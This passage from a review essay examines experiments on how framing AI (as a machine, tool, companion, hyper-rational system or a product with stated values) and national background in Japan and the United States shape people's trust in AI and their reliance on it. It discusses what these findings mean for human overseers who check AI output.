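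The letter experiment may also have been too small to detect the effect of its descriptions. With 31 people in one group and 33 in the other, it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.7 standard deviations. The caring and manipulative introductions to GPT-3 differed in rated effectiveness by about 0.5 standard deviations, which an experiment of this size would miss about half the time. The best estimate was that the negative description lowered expected performance by roughly 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, with a plausible range from nearly a full point lower to slightly higher. The researchers also tested nearly all of the negative group before starting on the positive one, instead of assigning people at random.

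So the letter experiment is good evidence that people tend to expect AI to help, but poor evidence that a warning can't change their minds. A clear warning that people have to understand seems to have some effect. Researchers can also use something more vivid than a paragraph. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) used videos that presented language models as machines, tools or companions.

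### Experiments from 2026

These three studies predate today's AI systems, and public opinion of AI may have changed since, but people still seem to expect more from anything labelled AI. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse. In one round, the researchers told the students that AI was predicting and smoothing the cursor's movements, and in another that an AI was using signals from a sensor under their hand. They also staged a minor setup error to make the story more believable.

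On a scale from 1 to 7, students rated their expected performance at 3.6 with the plain mouse and about 5.6 with either sham AI. Their throughput, which combines speed and accuracy by dividing the difficulty of each movement by the time it takes, hardly changed. It was 5.54 bits per second with the plain mouse, and 5.57 and 5.60 with the two sham AIs. Reported workload and usability did not differ reliably. Yet in interviews, students described the cursor as smoother or faster, and none of them suspected a trick. An experiment with 28 people could easily miss an improvement as small as the one in the letter task, so the two results don't contradict each other.

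This experiment is weak evidence about current AI systems because it involved no AI. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used six real language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude Sonnet 4. They showed 162 people a page that named a model and gave scores for its abilities, then secretly connected two-thirds of them to a weaker or stronger model than the one described. Participants used the model to generate an image, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms.

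Before the tasks, people whose page oversold the model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for people whose page undersold it. A modest description of an AI's competence can therefore lower expectations, at least when it consists of concrete scores and a comparison with better models. The methods section lists the first ratings before the page, in which case the page couldn't have influenced them. But a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in a thousand experiments, so the listed order is probably a mistake.

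After three tasks the ratings had moved closer together, but a gap remained. The quality of people's work depended on which model they had used, with no detectable effect from what they had read about it. On the acronym task, people with an oversold model submitted text about twice as similar to the model's wording as people with an undersold one did. That looks like greater reliance, but the oversold models were by design weaker on average, so the difference may have come from the models as much as from the descriptions.

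Morabito and colleagues explain why a description might change opinions without changing results. In their tasks, the model produces much of the work whatever the user thinks of it. But someone given advice has to decide whether to accept it, and that decision determines whether the final answer is right. An overseer makes the same kind of decision, so the unchanged scores in the puzzle, mouse and acronym tasks are weak evidence that a flattering description would leave an overseer's decisions unchanged.

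There is little direct evidence on such decisions. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Dirk Leffrang and Oliver Mueller, in which calling a standard statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they followed its advice. Logg and colleagues had found that people moved further towards advice labelled as an algorithm's than towards advice labelled as other people's. Once people know that advice comes from a machine, calling the machine "AI" may not affect how much they follow it. However, Kloft and colleagues describe an experiment by Steeven Villa and others in which people who expected a lot from a sham AI took greater risks with it than without it. An overseer who takes more risks might approve doubtful cases.

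The clearest change in reliance comes from describing an AI's values rather than its competence. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short personal texts with an AI that suggested wording. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values, which the researchers had compiled from GPT-4o's answers to 15 questions from an international values survey. Among people who had seen the chart, the AI-written share of the final text was on average 20% lower.

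Most of the AI's suggestions were neutral with respect to the values in the chart, so their content gave people little reason to reject them. Gao and colleagues think the chart made people aware that an AI can be biased, which encouraged them to write more themselves. This fits the chatbot experiment, in which people also responded to a statement about the machine's character. Because a text about someone's favourite food has no wrong answers, the chart experiment can show that people relied on the AI less, but not whether they became better at choosing which suggestions to reject.

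## Explanatory videos and news articles about AI

Overseers also start with ideas about AI in general, perhaps from a video explaining how chatbots work or a newspaper article about AI in hospitals. Several research teams have randomly assigned people to see such material, but nearly all measured only what people felt or believed. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports how often people gave the same answer as an AI system.

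### Machines, tools and companions

Chen and colleagues made three videos about language models, each under five minutes. The videos share a narrator, an animation style and an explanation of how models learn from huge amounts of text. They differ mainly in one section, which the researchers based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people can explain a complicated thing by its mechanism, its purpose or its intentions.

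In the machine video, the narrator explains that a model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word. Given the words "My favorite summer activity is going to the", it assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and picks one of the most likely, perhaps "beach" or "mountains". The tool video covers uses such as summarising text and practising for a job interview, and gives tips on wording requests. In the companion video, the narrator calls language models "social and intelligent beings" and compares talking to one with talking to a close friend who truly cares. The model appears as a robot figure in this video and as a box in the others.

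Some of these pictures were already familiar. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected metaphors for AI from the American public, including tools, personal assistants, librarians and children.

None of the videos presents AI as hyper-rational, and the machine video works against that image by showing a device that picks among likely words and may answer the same question differently the next time. The experiments therefore test the effect of learning how a language model works, not of believing it is infallible.

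In November 2024, 470 American adults with little knowledge of AI watched one of the videos or no video. They rated from 1 to 7 how capable language models are of 40 things, such as remembering, having intentions and feeling tired. People who watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The gap was about half a point for both cognitive abilities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but there was no gap for bodily abilities such as feeling tired. The gap remained when the researchers left out the five abilities that the companion video mentions, so viewers had drawn some conclusions beyond what it said.

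Attributing more of a mind to a model was not associated with trusting it more. Trust in the models' outputs was highest after the tool video (4.77) and lowest after the companion video (4.31), with the other two groups in between. The videos' closing lines may have contributed to the difference. The tool video ends by mentioning how to get reliable information from language models, while the companion video ends by mentioning when people can trust them, which could remind viewers that sometimes they can't.

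### Eight questions for Theta

In August 2025, Chen and colleagues showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, leaving out anyone who used language models more than twice a week. The companion video again led people to attribute greater mental abilities to language models. This time, participants also answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system called Theta. They chose between two answers to each question, such as 7 or 30 seconds for the time food takes to travel from the mouth to the stomach.

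Each of Theta's eight answers came with an explanation of about 100 words. Four answers were right and four were wrong, and two explanations in each group contradicted themselves. For example, one began by confirming that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, but later mentioned that the government had completely banned diving there.

The measure of reliance was how often participants gave the same answer as Theta. Overall they did so 75.5% of the time, and the videos made no significant difference:

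| Group | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |

Agreement with Theta is a behavioural measure, but it measures reliance only loosely because participants didn't answer before seeing Theta's answer. The figures therefore include people who would have given the same answer anyway. The questions also seem to have invited common misconceptions. Participants agreed with about 80% of Theta's wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, which gives a sensitivity (d′) of about −0.29, where 0 is chance. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but participants showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

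The companion video's effect on belief was probably too small to produce a visible change in agreement. In an exploratory analysis, each extra point in people's ratings of language models' cognitive abilities was associated with about 18% higher odds of agreeing with Theta. The companion video had raised those ratings by about half a point. Even if the relationship were entirely causal, that would raise agreement from 75% to between 76% and 77%, and each group's estimate has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The experiment can rule out a large effect of the companion video on reliance, but not one this small.

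Using Theta also seems to have weakened some of the beliefs. Half of the participants rated the models' mental abilities before the questions and half afterwards. Among people who had watched the companion video, those who had already used Theta gave lower ratings for cognitive abilities (5.41 against 5.83). The same was true after the tool video (4.79 against 5.33). Lower ratings were reasonable, since Theta was wrong half the time and often contradicted itself. However, there was no significant change across all participants, and neither result would remain significant after correcting for testing four groups. Ratings of emotional abilities did not change significantly.

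### Rejecting answers that contradict themselves

The machine video's one effect was on answers that contradicted themselves. All groups agreed with these less often, but the drop was larger among people who had watched this video. Those viewers agreed with 57% of the contradictory answers, compared with 62% for all participants, which implies about 64% in the other three groups. Each person saw four such answers, so the video led to roughly one extra rejection for every three or four viewers.

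Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of language models as machines may help people stay vigilant. Their method gives this idea some support. They had GPT-4o write the contradictory answers and, for most of them, told it to include a contradiction that a careful reader would probably catch and a skimmer would miss. People who had watched the machine video may therefore have read more carefully. Or they may have noticed no more contradictions than anyone else but taken them more seriously, because they had just learned that a model builds its answers out of likely words.

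Whatever the reason, rejecting these answers did not make anyone's decisions better by itself, because half of the contradictory answers were right. With two possible answers, rejecting Theta's meant choosing the other one. When the system is right half the time, a person's accuracy depends only on the gap between two rates of agreement:

share of right decisions = ½ + ½ × (agreement with right answers − agreement with wrong answers)

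Someone who rejects more answers, right and wrong in equal measure, keeps the same gap and the same accuracy. This happened across the whole sample, where people agreed with 85% of consistent answers and 62% of contradictory ones but were right 45% of the time in both cases.

Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each video, so the machine video might still have improved accuracy. If its viewers' extra rejections had all been of wrong answers, their accuracy on contradictory answers would have risen by about 7 percentage points. That would have raised the average for the whole sample by less than 2 points, too little for the experiment to detect. But participants in general rejected contradictory answers regardless of whether the answers were right, so there is little reason to think this group did better.

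Theta was right about half the time on both consistent and contradictory answers. Measured against that rate, the machine video improved viewers' calibration on contradictory answers and slightly worsened it on consistent ones. Viewers agreed with 57% of contradictory answers, which was closer to Theta's accuracy than the other groups came, but they also agreed with 87% of consistent answers, against about 84% in the other groups. They had become more responsive to consistency, which in this experiment was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Mishra and colleagues found something similar when people judged used-car prices and gave weight to an equally uninformative sign of agreement.

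Outside the laboratory, a contradiction probably does indicate a problem. Suppose a system contradicts itself in 20 answers to two-option questions, and only 6 are right. An overseer who accepts 64% of them at random makes about 8.9 right decisions on average, and one who accepts 57% makes about 9.4. If 12 of the 20 were right, accepting 57% instead of 64% would lower the total from about 10.6 to 10.3. Rejecting more of the contradictory answers helps only if more than half of them are wrong.

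Unlike the participants, most overseers can also look the answer up. In the experiment, when answers were contradictory, people spent longer on the question (an average of 77 seconds against 57) and were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question for Theta (43% against 22%). If the machine message makes people quicker to stop and check, it could be more useful at work than it was in the experiment. A fair test would let people check, and would make contradictory answers wrong more often than consistent ones.

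### A chatbot free of prejudice and fatigue

The closest test of the hyper-rational image in a news article comes from Germany. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments run in August 2025. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first experiment, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that answers patients' questions. According to the article, medical professionals had compared the chatbot's answers with doctors' answers and preferred the chatbot's in 79% of cases.

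The researchers varied two paragraphs. The first described either the progress such systems could bring, such as faster access to medical information, or their risks, such as invented facts and unclear liability. The second made the chatbot seem either humanlike or machine-like, or was left out.

The machine-like paragraph in the supplement to *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* matches the hyper-rational image almost word for word. It describes the chatbot as mechanically precise and always factual, patient and systematic, and its answers as free of the personal prejudice, emotional distortion and fatigue that lead human professionals into error.

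Silva Luna and colleagues measured trust by asking people to rate statements such as "I can trust AI systems that provide scientific information" from 1 to 7. They report that progress framing raised trust by 0.43 points and the machine-like paragraph raised it by 0.48, but each figure applies to only part of the sample. The 0.43 gain is for people who saw neither description of the chatbot, and the 0.48 gain is for people who had read about risks. The figures for the other combinations follow from the paper's regression coefficients. The table shows how much higher trust was in each group than among people who read about risks and saw neither description.

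| Description of the chatbot | After the risk paragraph | After the progress paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.43 |
| Humanlike | +0.28 | +0.31 |
| Machine-like | +0.48 | +0.43 |

The hyper-rational description raised trust by about a third of a standard deviation among people who had read the risk paragraph, enough to cancel out the effect of reading about risks. It did not raise trust among those who had read the progress paragraph. Silva Luna and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that the descriptions would raise trust most after the progress paragraph. They suggest that the description reassured people who had read about risks, while those who had read about progress didn't need reassurance.

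This pattern is worrying for oversight. The risk paragraph warned readers that the chatbot can make up plausible falsehoods, which anyone checking its answers needs to know. The next paragraph did not address that warning, since a system free of fatigue and emotion can still invent facts. Yet readers who saw both paragraphs trusted AI about as much as readers who had never seen the warning.

The researchers also tested why the machine-like description worked. The description raised agreement with the machine heuristic, and people who agreed more with the heuristic trusted AI more. But one heuristic question was whether the chatbot in the article was extremely reliable, and one trust question was whether AI systems that answer scientific questions are reliable. Part of this link could come from people giving the same answer twice. The heuristic questions may also have largely measured whether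 people remembered the article, which had just described the chatbot as precise, reliable and factual.

People's earlier views mattered more than anything in the article. Each extra point on a seven-point index of AI competence was associated with 0.76 points more trust. The index measured more than competence. It combined knowledge and use of AI with attitudes such as the belief that AI will improve one's life, so it's unsurprising that people who scored higher also trusted AI more.

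Every version of the article ended by proposing that chatbots draft answers for doctors to check and edit. That would be a form of human oversight, but participants did not do any in the experiment. All the outcomes were questionnaire measures, covering trust, credibility, usefulness and intention to use the system.

### When readers go on to use a chatbot

In Silva Luna and colleagues' other experiment, 868 people read about either progress or risk in an article on ChatGPT and Germany's shortage of skilled workers. They then talked to a real chatbot about connecting brains to computers. The chatbot was either Kai, which had a human picture and a warm style, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a computer chip and gave concise, factual replies.

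The article's framing had no significant direct effect on how people rated the chatbot. Progress framing raised trust by 0.11 points, with a plausible range from 0.11 lower to 0.32 higher. Some evidence suggested that the progress article raised trust indirectly by making people less afraid, since less fearful people trusted AI more, but this effect was only about 0.05 points. People did not trust InfoBot significantly more than Kai. The clearest effect of the design was that people felt more of a personal connection with Kai.

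The two German experiments used different articles, so they do not establish that using a system wipes out the effect of reading about it. The first article was about the kind of system that readers then rated, while the second was about jobs and the ratings concerned AI as a source of scientific information. An article about one use of AI may have little influence on opinions about another. Using a system could still weaken the effect of reading about it, as using Theta may have weakened beliefs in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

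Both German samples also contained many careless respondents. The preregistered rule would have excluded anyone who gave the same response to every item in more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of each sample, so the researchers relaxed the rule to five or more blocks before analysing the data. Careless answers usually make real effects look smaller, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting the absence of effects.

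### Stories about AI in general

A story about AI as a whole may influence people less than a description of the system they are about to judge. Guidi, Reina and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI*, gave each of 280 Italians either a history of AI, a description of how well AI performs on language and thinking tasks, or a recipe for tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI in medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and rated how far they would trust it and follow its recommendations.

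Trust did not differ significantly among readers of the three texts. On a seven-point scale, people's willingness to follow the AI's recommendations averaged 4.51 after the performance text, 4.25 after the history and 4.30 after the recipe. An experiment of this size would often miss a difference smaller than about a third of a point. Readers also found the performance text the hardest to understand, rating its comprehensibility 3.22 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for the history and 4.58 for the recipe.

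The AI's purpose mattered far more. People trusted it most in insurance, a little less in medicine and much less in personal relationships. Because the systems were hypothetical, all of these results reflect attitudes, including people's statements that they would follow the AI's advice.

*The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) also found large differences between uses of AI. In the study, 1,491 members of a nationally representative American panel read three short news items, on language, medicine and dating. Half read only about AI, and the rest read about other scientific advances. After each item, participants rated their agreement with five statements. Only one was about trust, and it said that the participant trusted the advance based on the information provided.

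People trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones in all three areas. The gap was 0.75 standard deviations for language, 0.23 for medicine and 1.22 for dating. Nikolova and Angrisani treat this as the effect of learning about AI, but the items differed in much more than whether they involved AI. In the dating pair, for example, one item described romantic relationships with chatbots and the other the brain chemistry of love. Someone can accept a finding about brain chemistry and think falling in love with a chatbot is a bad idea without having any general view about how reliable AI is.

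The medical items were better matched, since one described an algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images and the other an experimental treatment for ovarian cancer. The gap was also smallest in medicine. Ratings of excitement, fear, understanding and benefit to humanity accounted for about 90% of that gap, with excitement contributing the most. So even this gap may have had more to do with how exciting the news was than with doubts about a machine's accuracy.

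The study can't show whether reading about AI makes people trust it more or less, because the researchers did not measure trust in AI beforehand and had no group that read nothing. The study also measured only attitudes, and participants never had to decide whether to accept the cancer algorithm's result for a particular image.

Framing can also change opinions of an article more obviously than opinions of the technology. In *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026), people read positive or negative news articles about robots that work alongside factory staff. They rated the positive articles more favourably, especially in emotional terms. This confirms that readers noticed the slant, but they could have done so without adopting it. The study's other outcomes, such as the perceived risks and benefits of the robots, were also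 attitudes.

### Independence and feelings

Stories about AI often combine acting independently with having feelings, though an AI could have one quality without the other. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, which reports four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. The descriptions varied in whether Corion could turn itself on and choose its own goals, and in whether it had moods and sensations. For example, one Corion switched itself on when a cool breeze entered the room, while another felt intense pleasure at the breeze.

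People believed what they read. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated Corion's autonomy at about 75 when the text described it as autonomous and 12 when the text said it was not. They also inferred qualities that the text didn't mention. When they learned only that Corion was autonomous, they rated its capacity for feelings about 30 points higher than when they learned that it was not. When they learned only that it had feelings, their ratings of its autonomy rose by about 37 points. These inferences were much weaker in the two later experiments, which gave explicit information about both qualities.

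This matters for how suppliers describe their products. Someone who hears only that a system is "autonomous" may assume it has other abilities too. Pauketat and colleagues measured how much of a mind people attributed to Corion, including analytical thinking and feelings. Describing Corion as autonomous raised the total by about 28 points out of 100. They did not ask how often people expected Corion to be wrong, so it is unclear whether the assumptions extend to accuracy.

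The descriptions had much smaller effects on views of AI in general. Reading about an autonomous Corion made people see AI as more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy, but only by about 0.28 standard deviations in the earliest and about 0.1 in the largest, and it did not change support for banning advanced AI. Describing Corion as having feelings increased perceived harm in one experiment and had no significant effect in the other two. These outcomes were all attitudes, so the experiments could not show whether an overseer who found AI more threatening would check its work more carefully or reject good outputs along with bad ones.

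### How much of the attitude reaches behaviour

The largest effect of the German article's hyper-rational description on trust was about 0.36 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of .425 between trust scores and following advice were causal, that effect would raise reliance by about 0.15 standard deviations. If half of an organisation's overseers had read about risks and half about progress, the average effect would be half as large.

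The true figure may be closer to zero. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reviews research in which people's opinions of AI advice did not match how much they relied on it. In one of the studies it cites, radiologists thought less of the same advice when it was labeled as coming from AI, but the label did not change how much they relied on it or how accurate they were.

However, a message can change people's behaviour without first changing their trust. The machine video changed how people responded to contradictory answers without changing how often they agreed overall. Gao and colleagues also found that people used less of an AI's text after seeing a chart of its supposed values. They varied whether people saw the chart alone, after answering questions about their own values, or with their own values alongside for comparison. The chart described the assistant that people were about to use, whereas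 Chen and colleagues' videos were about language models in general and never mentioned Theta. A message about a specific system may be more likely to affect how people use it, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

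## Japan and the United States

A five-minute video is much less exposure to stories than a childhood of cartoons. Comparing countries is one way to look for the effect of longer exposure, because children in different countries grow up with different stories. According to a familiar claim, Japanese people trust machines more than Americans do because they grew up with friendly robots such as Astro Boy, while Americans grew up with *The Terminator*.

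### The claim and the stories behind it

The best-known version is *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*, an MIT Media Lab essay by the lab's former director, Joi Ito. Ito says that Japanese people have no fear of robots and are even looking forward to them. He attributes this to Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, in which rocks, tools and houses all have spirits, so a robot with a spirit would not seem strange. He also quotes Osamu Tezuka, the creator of Astro Boy, as saying that "we accept robots easily along with the wide world about us".

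Researchers repeat the claim. *Robot-Friendly Cities* (2019) cites Ito's view in discussing where robots will most easily share public spaces with people, and *Designing Robotic Movement* (2023) contrasts Skynet with Astro Boy and Doraemon. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) also contrasts Astro Boy with the Terminator, but adds that most Japanese families are rather unwilling to let robots care for elderly relatives.

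Astro Boy is a robot with human emotions who goes to school and fights crime. His inventor built him to replace a dead son and then rejected him. Doraemon is a robot cat from the 22nd century who helps a boy, Nobita, with gadgets from a magic pocket. Tran notes in *Doraemon's Gadget Lab* (2025) that the gadgets often have unintended and funny consequences. Neither character fits the image of machines as hyper-rational well. A child who learned about machines from Doraemon would expect them to mean well but still cause trouble, which is a reasonable attitude for an overseer.

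The two countries' stories also differ less than the claim suggests. Ito concedes that the West has R2-D2 and Rosie, the robot maid in *The Jetsons*. Meiji University points out that the world of Astro Boy has a Robot Act with 13 articles, so people there evidently thought robots needed rules. In the film surveys, Americans who remembered threatening robots were no more anxious about robots than anyone else, which weakens the American half of the claim.

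Šabanović (2014) argues in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* that Japan's robot tradition is partly a recent invention. Popular Japanese images from the 1930s showed threatening machines arriving from abroad. Edo-period mechanical dolls, now presented as the ancestors of Japanese robots, had become relatively obscure before interest in them revived in the 1960s. Government, industry and universities have since encouraged the public to accept robots. The 2005 World Expo in Aichi, which had more than 22 million visitors, displayed about a hundred robots, some of which cleaned, gave directions or looked after children. If Japanese people do like robots, these efforts may have contributed as much as comics did.

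### Attitude surveys

Surveys began to contradict the claim twenty years ago. *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots* (Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues, 2005) compared Chinese, Dutch and Japanese participants and found that the Japanese were the most concerned about robots' impact on society. *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues, 2007) reported results from 467 people from seven countries who completed the Negative Attitudes Toward Robots Scale. Americans were the least negative about dealing with robots, averaging 1.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, though the difference from the Japanese average of 1.75 was not statistically significant.

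About half of these people belonged to online communities for fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, so the overall averages are weak evidence of the general public's attitudes. The paper also gives separate averages for fans and non-fans, but under the wrong headings. Reordering them makes them consistent with the overall averages for all seven countries. The corrected figures for Japan and the United States are below, and higher numbers mean more negative attitudes.

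| | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Aibo fans: dealing with robots | 1.57 | 1.51 |
| Aibo fans: robots' influence on society | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Others: dealing with robots | 2.04 | 1.45 |
| Others: robots' influence on society | 3.17 | 2.40 |

Fans in the two countries had similar attitudes. Among non-fans, the Japanese were clearly more negative on both topics, the opposite of what the claim predicts. However, only 22 of the non-fans were American, and all the non-fans came from universities and research institutes. On a third topic, robots with emotions, the American non-fans were more negative (3.38 against 3.09), but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

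*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) found slight support for the claim among staff at a Japanese and an American university. Because 95% of the Japanese participants were men, the fairest comparison is between men. On a scale from −3 (strongly preferring people) to 3 (strongly preferring robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. Participants also took an implicit association test, which infers what people associate from how fast they sort pictures and words into pairs of categories. Both groups associated pleasant words more with humans than with robots, by the same margin. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so somewhat more strongly.

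This study, unlike most comparisons of countries, measured people's contact with robots, both in stories and in person. Japanese men reported an average of 11.8 experiences, such as reading about robots, watching programmes about them or building one, compared with 7.0 for American men. But within each country, people with more of these experiences were only slightly more inclined to prefer robots. The correlations were .15 in Japan and .13 in the United States, so experience accounted for about 2% of the variation in preference.

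People who said they were not at all familiar with robots felt warmer towards them than the others did (1.53 against 0.45 on a scale from −5 to 5). MacDorman and colleagues suggest that these people were picturing characters from popular culture, while people with experience were picturing laboratory machines. If so, the warmth that stories create may not extend to the software an overseer has to check.

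Later research has not supported the claim either. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed two decades of studies on culture and robots. It found that people in Japan and Korea had more exposure to robots but saw them less positively than people in countries such as the United States and France, perhaps because their expectations were more realistic.

The argument from Shinto also implies that Japanese people should readily see machines as humanlike. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with GPT-4o for about four minutes. Participants in Japan, the United States, Germany and South Korea gave it an average rating of 3.29 out of 5 for being humanlike, well below the 3.98 average in the other six countries.

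### Taking advantage of a machine

Attitudes predict behaviour poorly, so games with real money are a useful check. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues compared 600 people recruited in Japan with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each participant played one game, once, with either a person or an AI.

In the Trust Game, the first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players choose at the same time whether to cooperate. Both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can earn still more by betraying a partner who cooperates.

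| Share who cooperated | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust Game, first player: Japan | 68% | 79% |
| Trust Game, first player: United States | 74% | 78% |
| Trust Game, second player: Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust Game, second player: United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: United States | 49% | 36% |

American and Japanese players differed most when they moved second and already knew that their partner had cooperated. Two-thirds of the Americans took the money when that partner was an AI, but only a quarter did when it was a person. Japanese players treated AI and human partners much more alike.

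Players' feelings followed the same pattern. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner averaged 1.5 for guilt if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Japanese players who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5, about the same as those who had exploited a person. Guilt may have discouraged Japanese players from exploiting the AI, but Karpus and colleagues asked about it only after the game, so the link is a correlation.

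The evidence that Japanese players treated humans and AI exactly alike is weak. Among those who knew or expected that their partner would cooperate, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. There is stronger evidence that Japanese second players in the Trust Game favoured humans over AI less than American second players did. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this difference between the countries was not significant.

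The Japanese players were more considerate towards the AI than the Americans were, but they did not expect more cooperation from it. Across both games, 57% of Japanese players and 63% of Americans predicted that the AI would cooperate, a difference that was not significant. The first player has to trust the AI, risking a safe 30 points on its reply, and players in the two countries took that risk at almost the same rate (79% and 78%). ZME Science's *Westerners cheat AI agents while Japanese treat them with respect* linked the Japanese players' behavior to Astro Boy and said that familiarity with robots breeds trust, but these results do not show greater trust among the Japanese players.

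Karpus and colleagues also exclude cases in which people use AI as a tool for their own goals, as overseers usually do. A radiologist who rejects a program's reading takes nothing from the program. Consideration for machines would interfere with oversight only if overseers felt that overruling a machine wronged it, which the games did not test.

### Keeping the machine's words

In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to oversight. They asked employees in Japan and the United States to write three emails to an imaginary boss, such as a request for leave at short notice. Participants wrote the first alone. For the other two, they could click a button to see an AI draft, then edit or ignore it. One draft was direct, while the other was indirect and full of apologies, in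 line with Japanese office manners.

The measure of reliance was the share of words in the final email that came from the draft.

| | Indirect draft | Direct draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese participants | 0.904 | 0.869 |
| American participants | 0.937 | 0.945 |

Japanese participants kept slightly less of the AI's text than Americans did, and kept more when the draft suited Japanese style. The style made no significant difference for Americans. Sakai and colleagues suggest that being too blunt with a boss is riskier in Japan than being too polite is in the United States, so Japanese participants had more reason to edit.

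However, these averages include only people who opened both drafts, which 96.6% of the Japanese participants did but only 64.0% of the Americans. If people who didn't open a draft are counted as keeping none of it, the average share kept would be about 0.86 for the Japanese and between 0.60 and 0.70 for the Americans, depending on how many opened just one draft. The Japanese participants therefore relied on the AI more overall, even though those who opened both drafts edited them a little more.

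This is the best behavioural support for the familiar claim, but it isn't evidence that robot stories in particular are the cause. Some Americans who ignored the drafts said they wanted to express their own feelings, and one did not trust AI with "very intricate matters". Sakai and colleagues also cite a 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 50% of Americans, but only 28% of Japanese, were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life.

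Sakai and colleagues counted markers of indirectness and politeness, such as apologies, in the emails. Japanese participants used 3.7 fewer markers per 100 words when they edited the direct draft than when they wrote alone, and Americans used 4.9 more when they edited the indirect one. People in both countries edited lightly and submitted emails in a style unlike their own, though they might have edited more carefully if they had been writing to a real boss. The study can't measure sensitivity, because emails have no right answer.

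### Believing what it says

Liu (2026), in *AI as a Source of Scientific Information*, studied whether people believe an AI's claims. In the experiment, 671 people in Japan and the United States read scientific information attributed to either ChatGPT or a human expert. The text was the same under both labels, and Liu measured their attitudes to the topic before and after reading.

In both countries, the text changed attitudes at least as much when it was labelled as ChatGPT's as when it was labelled as the expert's, though it was less persuasive in Japan. Americans rated ChatGPT as less credible than the expert, while Japanese participants did not. The Americans therefore moved further towards what ChatGPT said, even though the credibility ratings alone suggest that the Japanese trusted AI more. Liu did not vary whether the information was true, so the experiment can't show which group would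 have been better at rejecting a false claim.

A person can therefore treat a machine considerately, keep its text or believe its claims without doing the other two. Consideration depends on whether they think a machine can be wronged. They may keep its text only because the wording is good enough and rewriting takes time. Believing a claim requires an opinion about whether the machine is likely to be right, which matters most to an overseer. A court officer might thank a chatbot, paste its summary into a report and still reject its risk estimate.

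### Why nationality is a weak measure of exposure

None of the three behavioural studies asked participants which robot stories they knew. The studies compared countries, and Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides their robot stories. Language differences complicate the email study, which counted words in Japanese and English. Written Japanese has no spaces between words, so the totals depend partly on how researchers divide the text.

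Institutions differ as well. MacDorman and colleagues note that Japanese companies that brought in robots tended to retrain workers, while American companies more often dismissed them. A Japanese factory worker could welcome a robot for that reason alone. Experience with AI also varies by country and changes quickly. Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in 2021, before ChatGPT, and compared it with older American data.

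People in different countries may also use rating scales differently. In *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?*, Zeng, Fechner and colleagues (2026) asked 345 people in Germany and Japan about a cleaning robot. On seven-point scales, Japanese participants reported less trust than German participants (5.00 against 5.25), less acceptance (5.44 against 5.74) and more fear (2.77 against 2.21). This looks like further evidence against the idea that people in Japan love robots.

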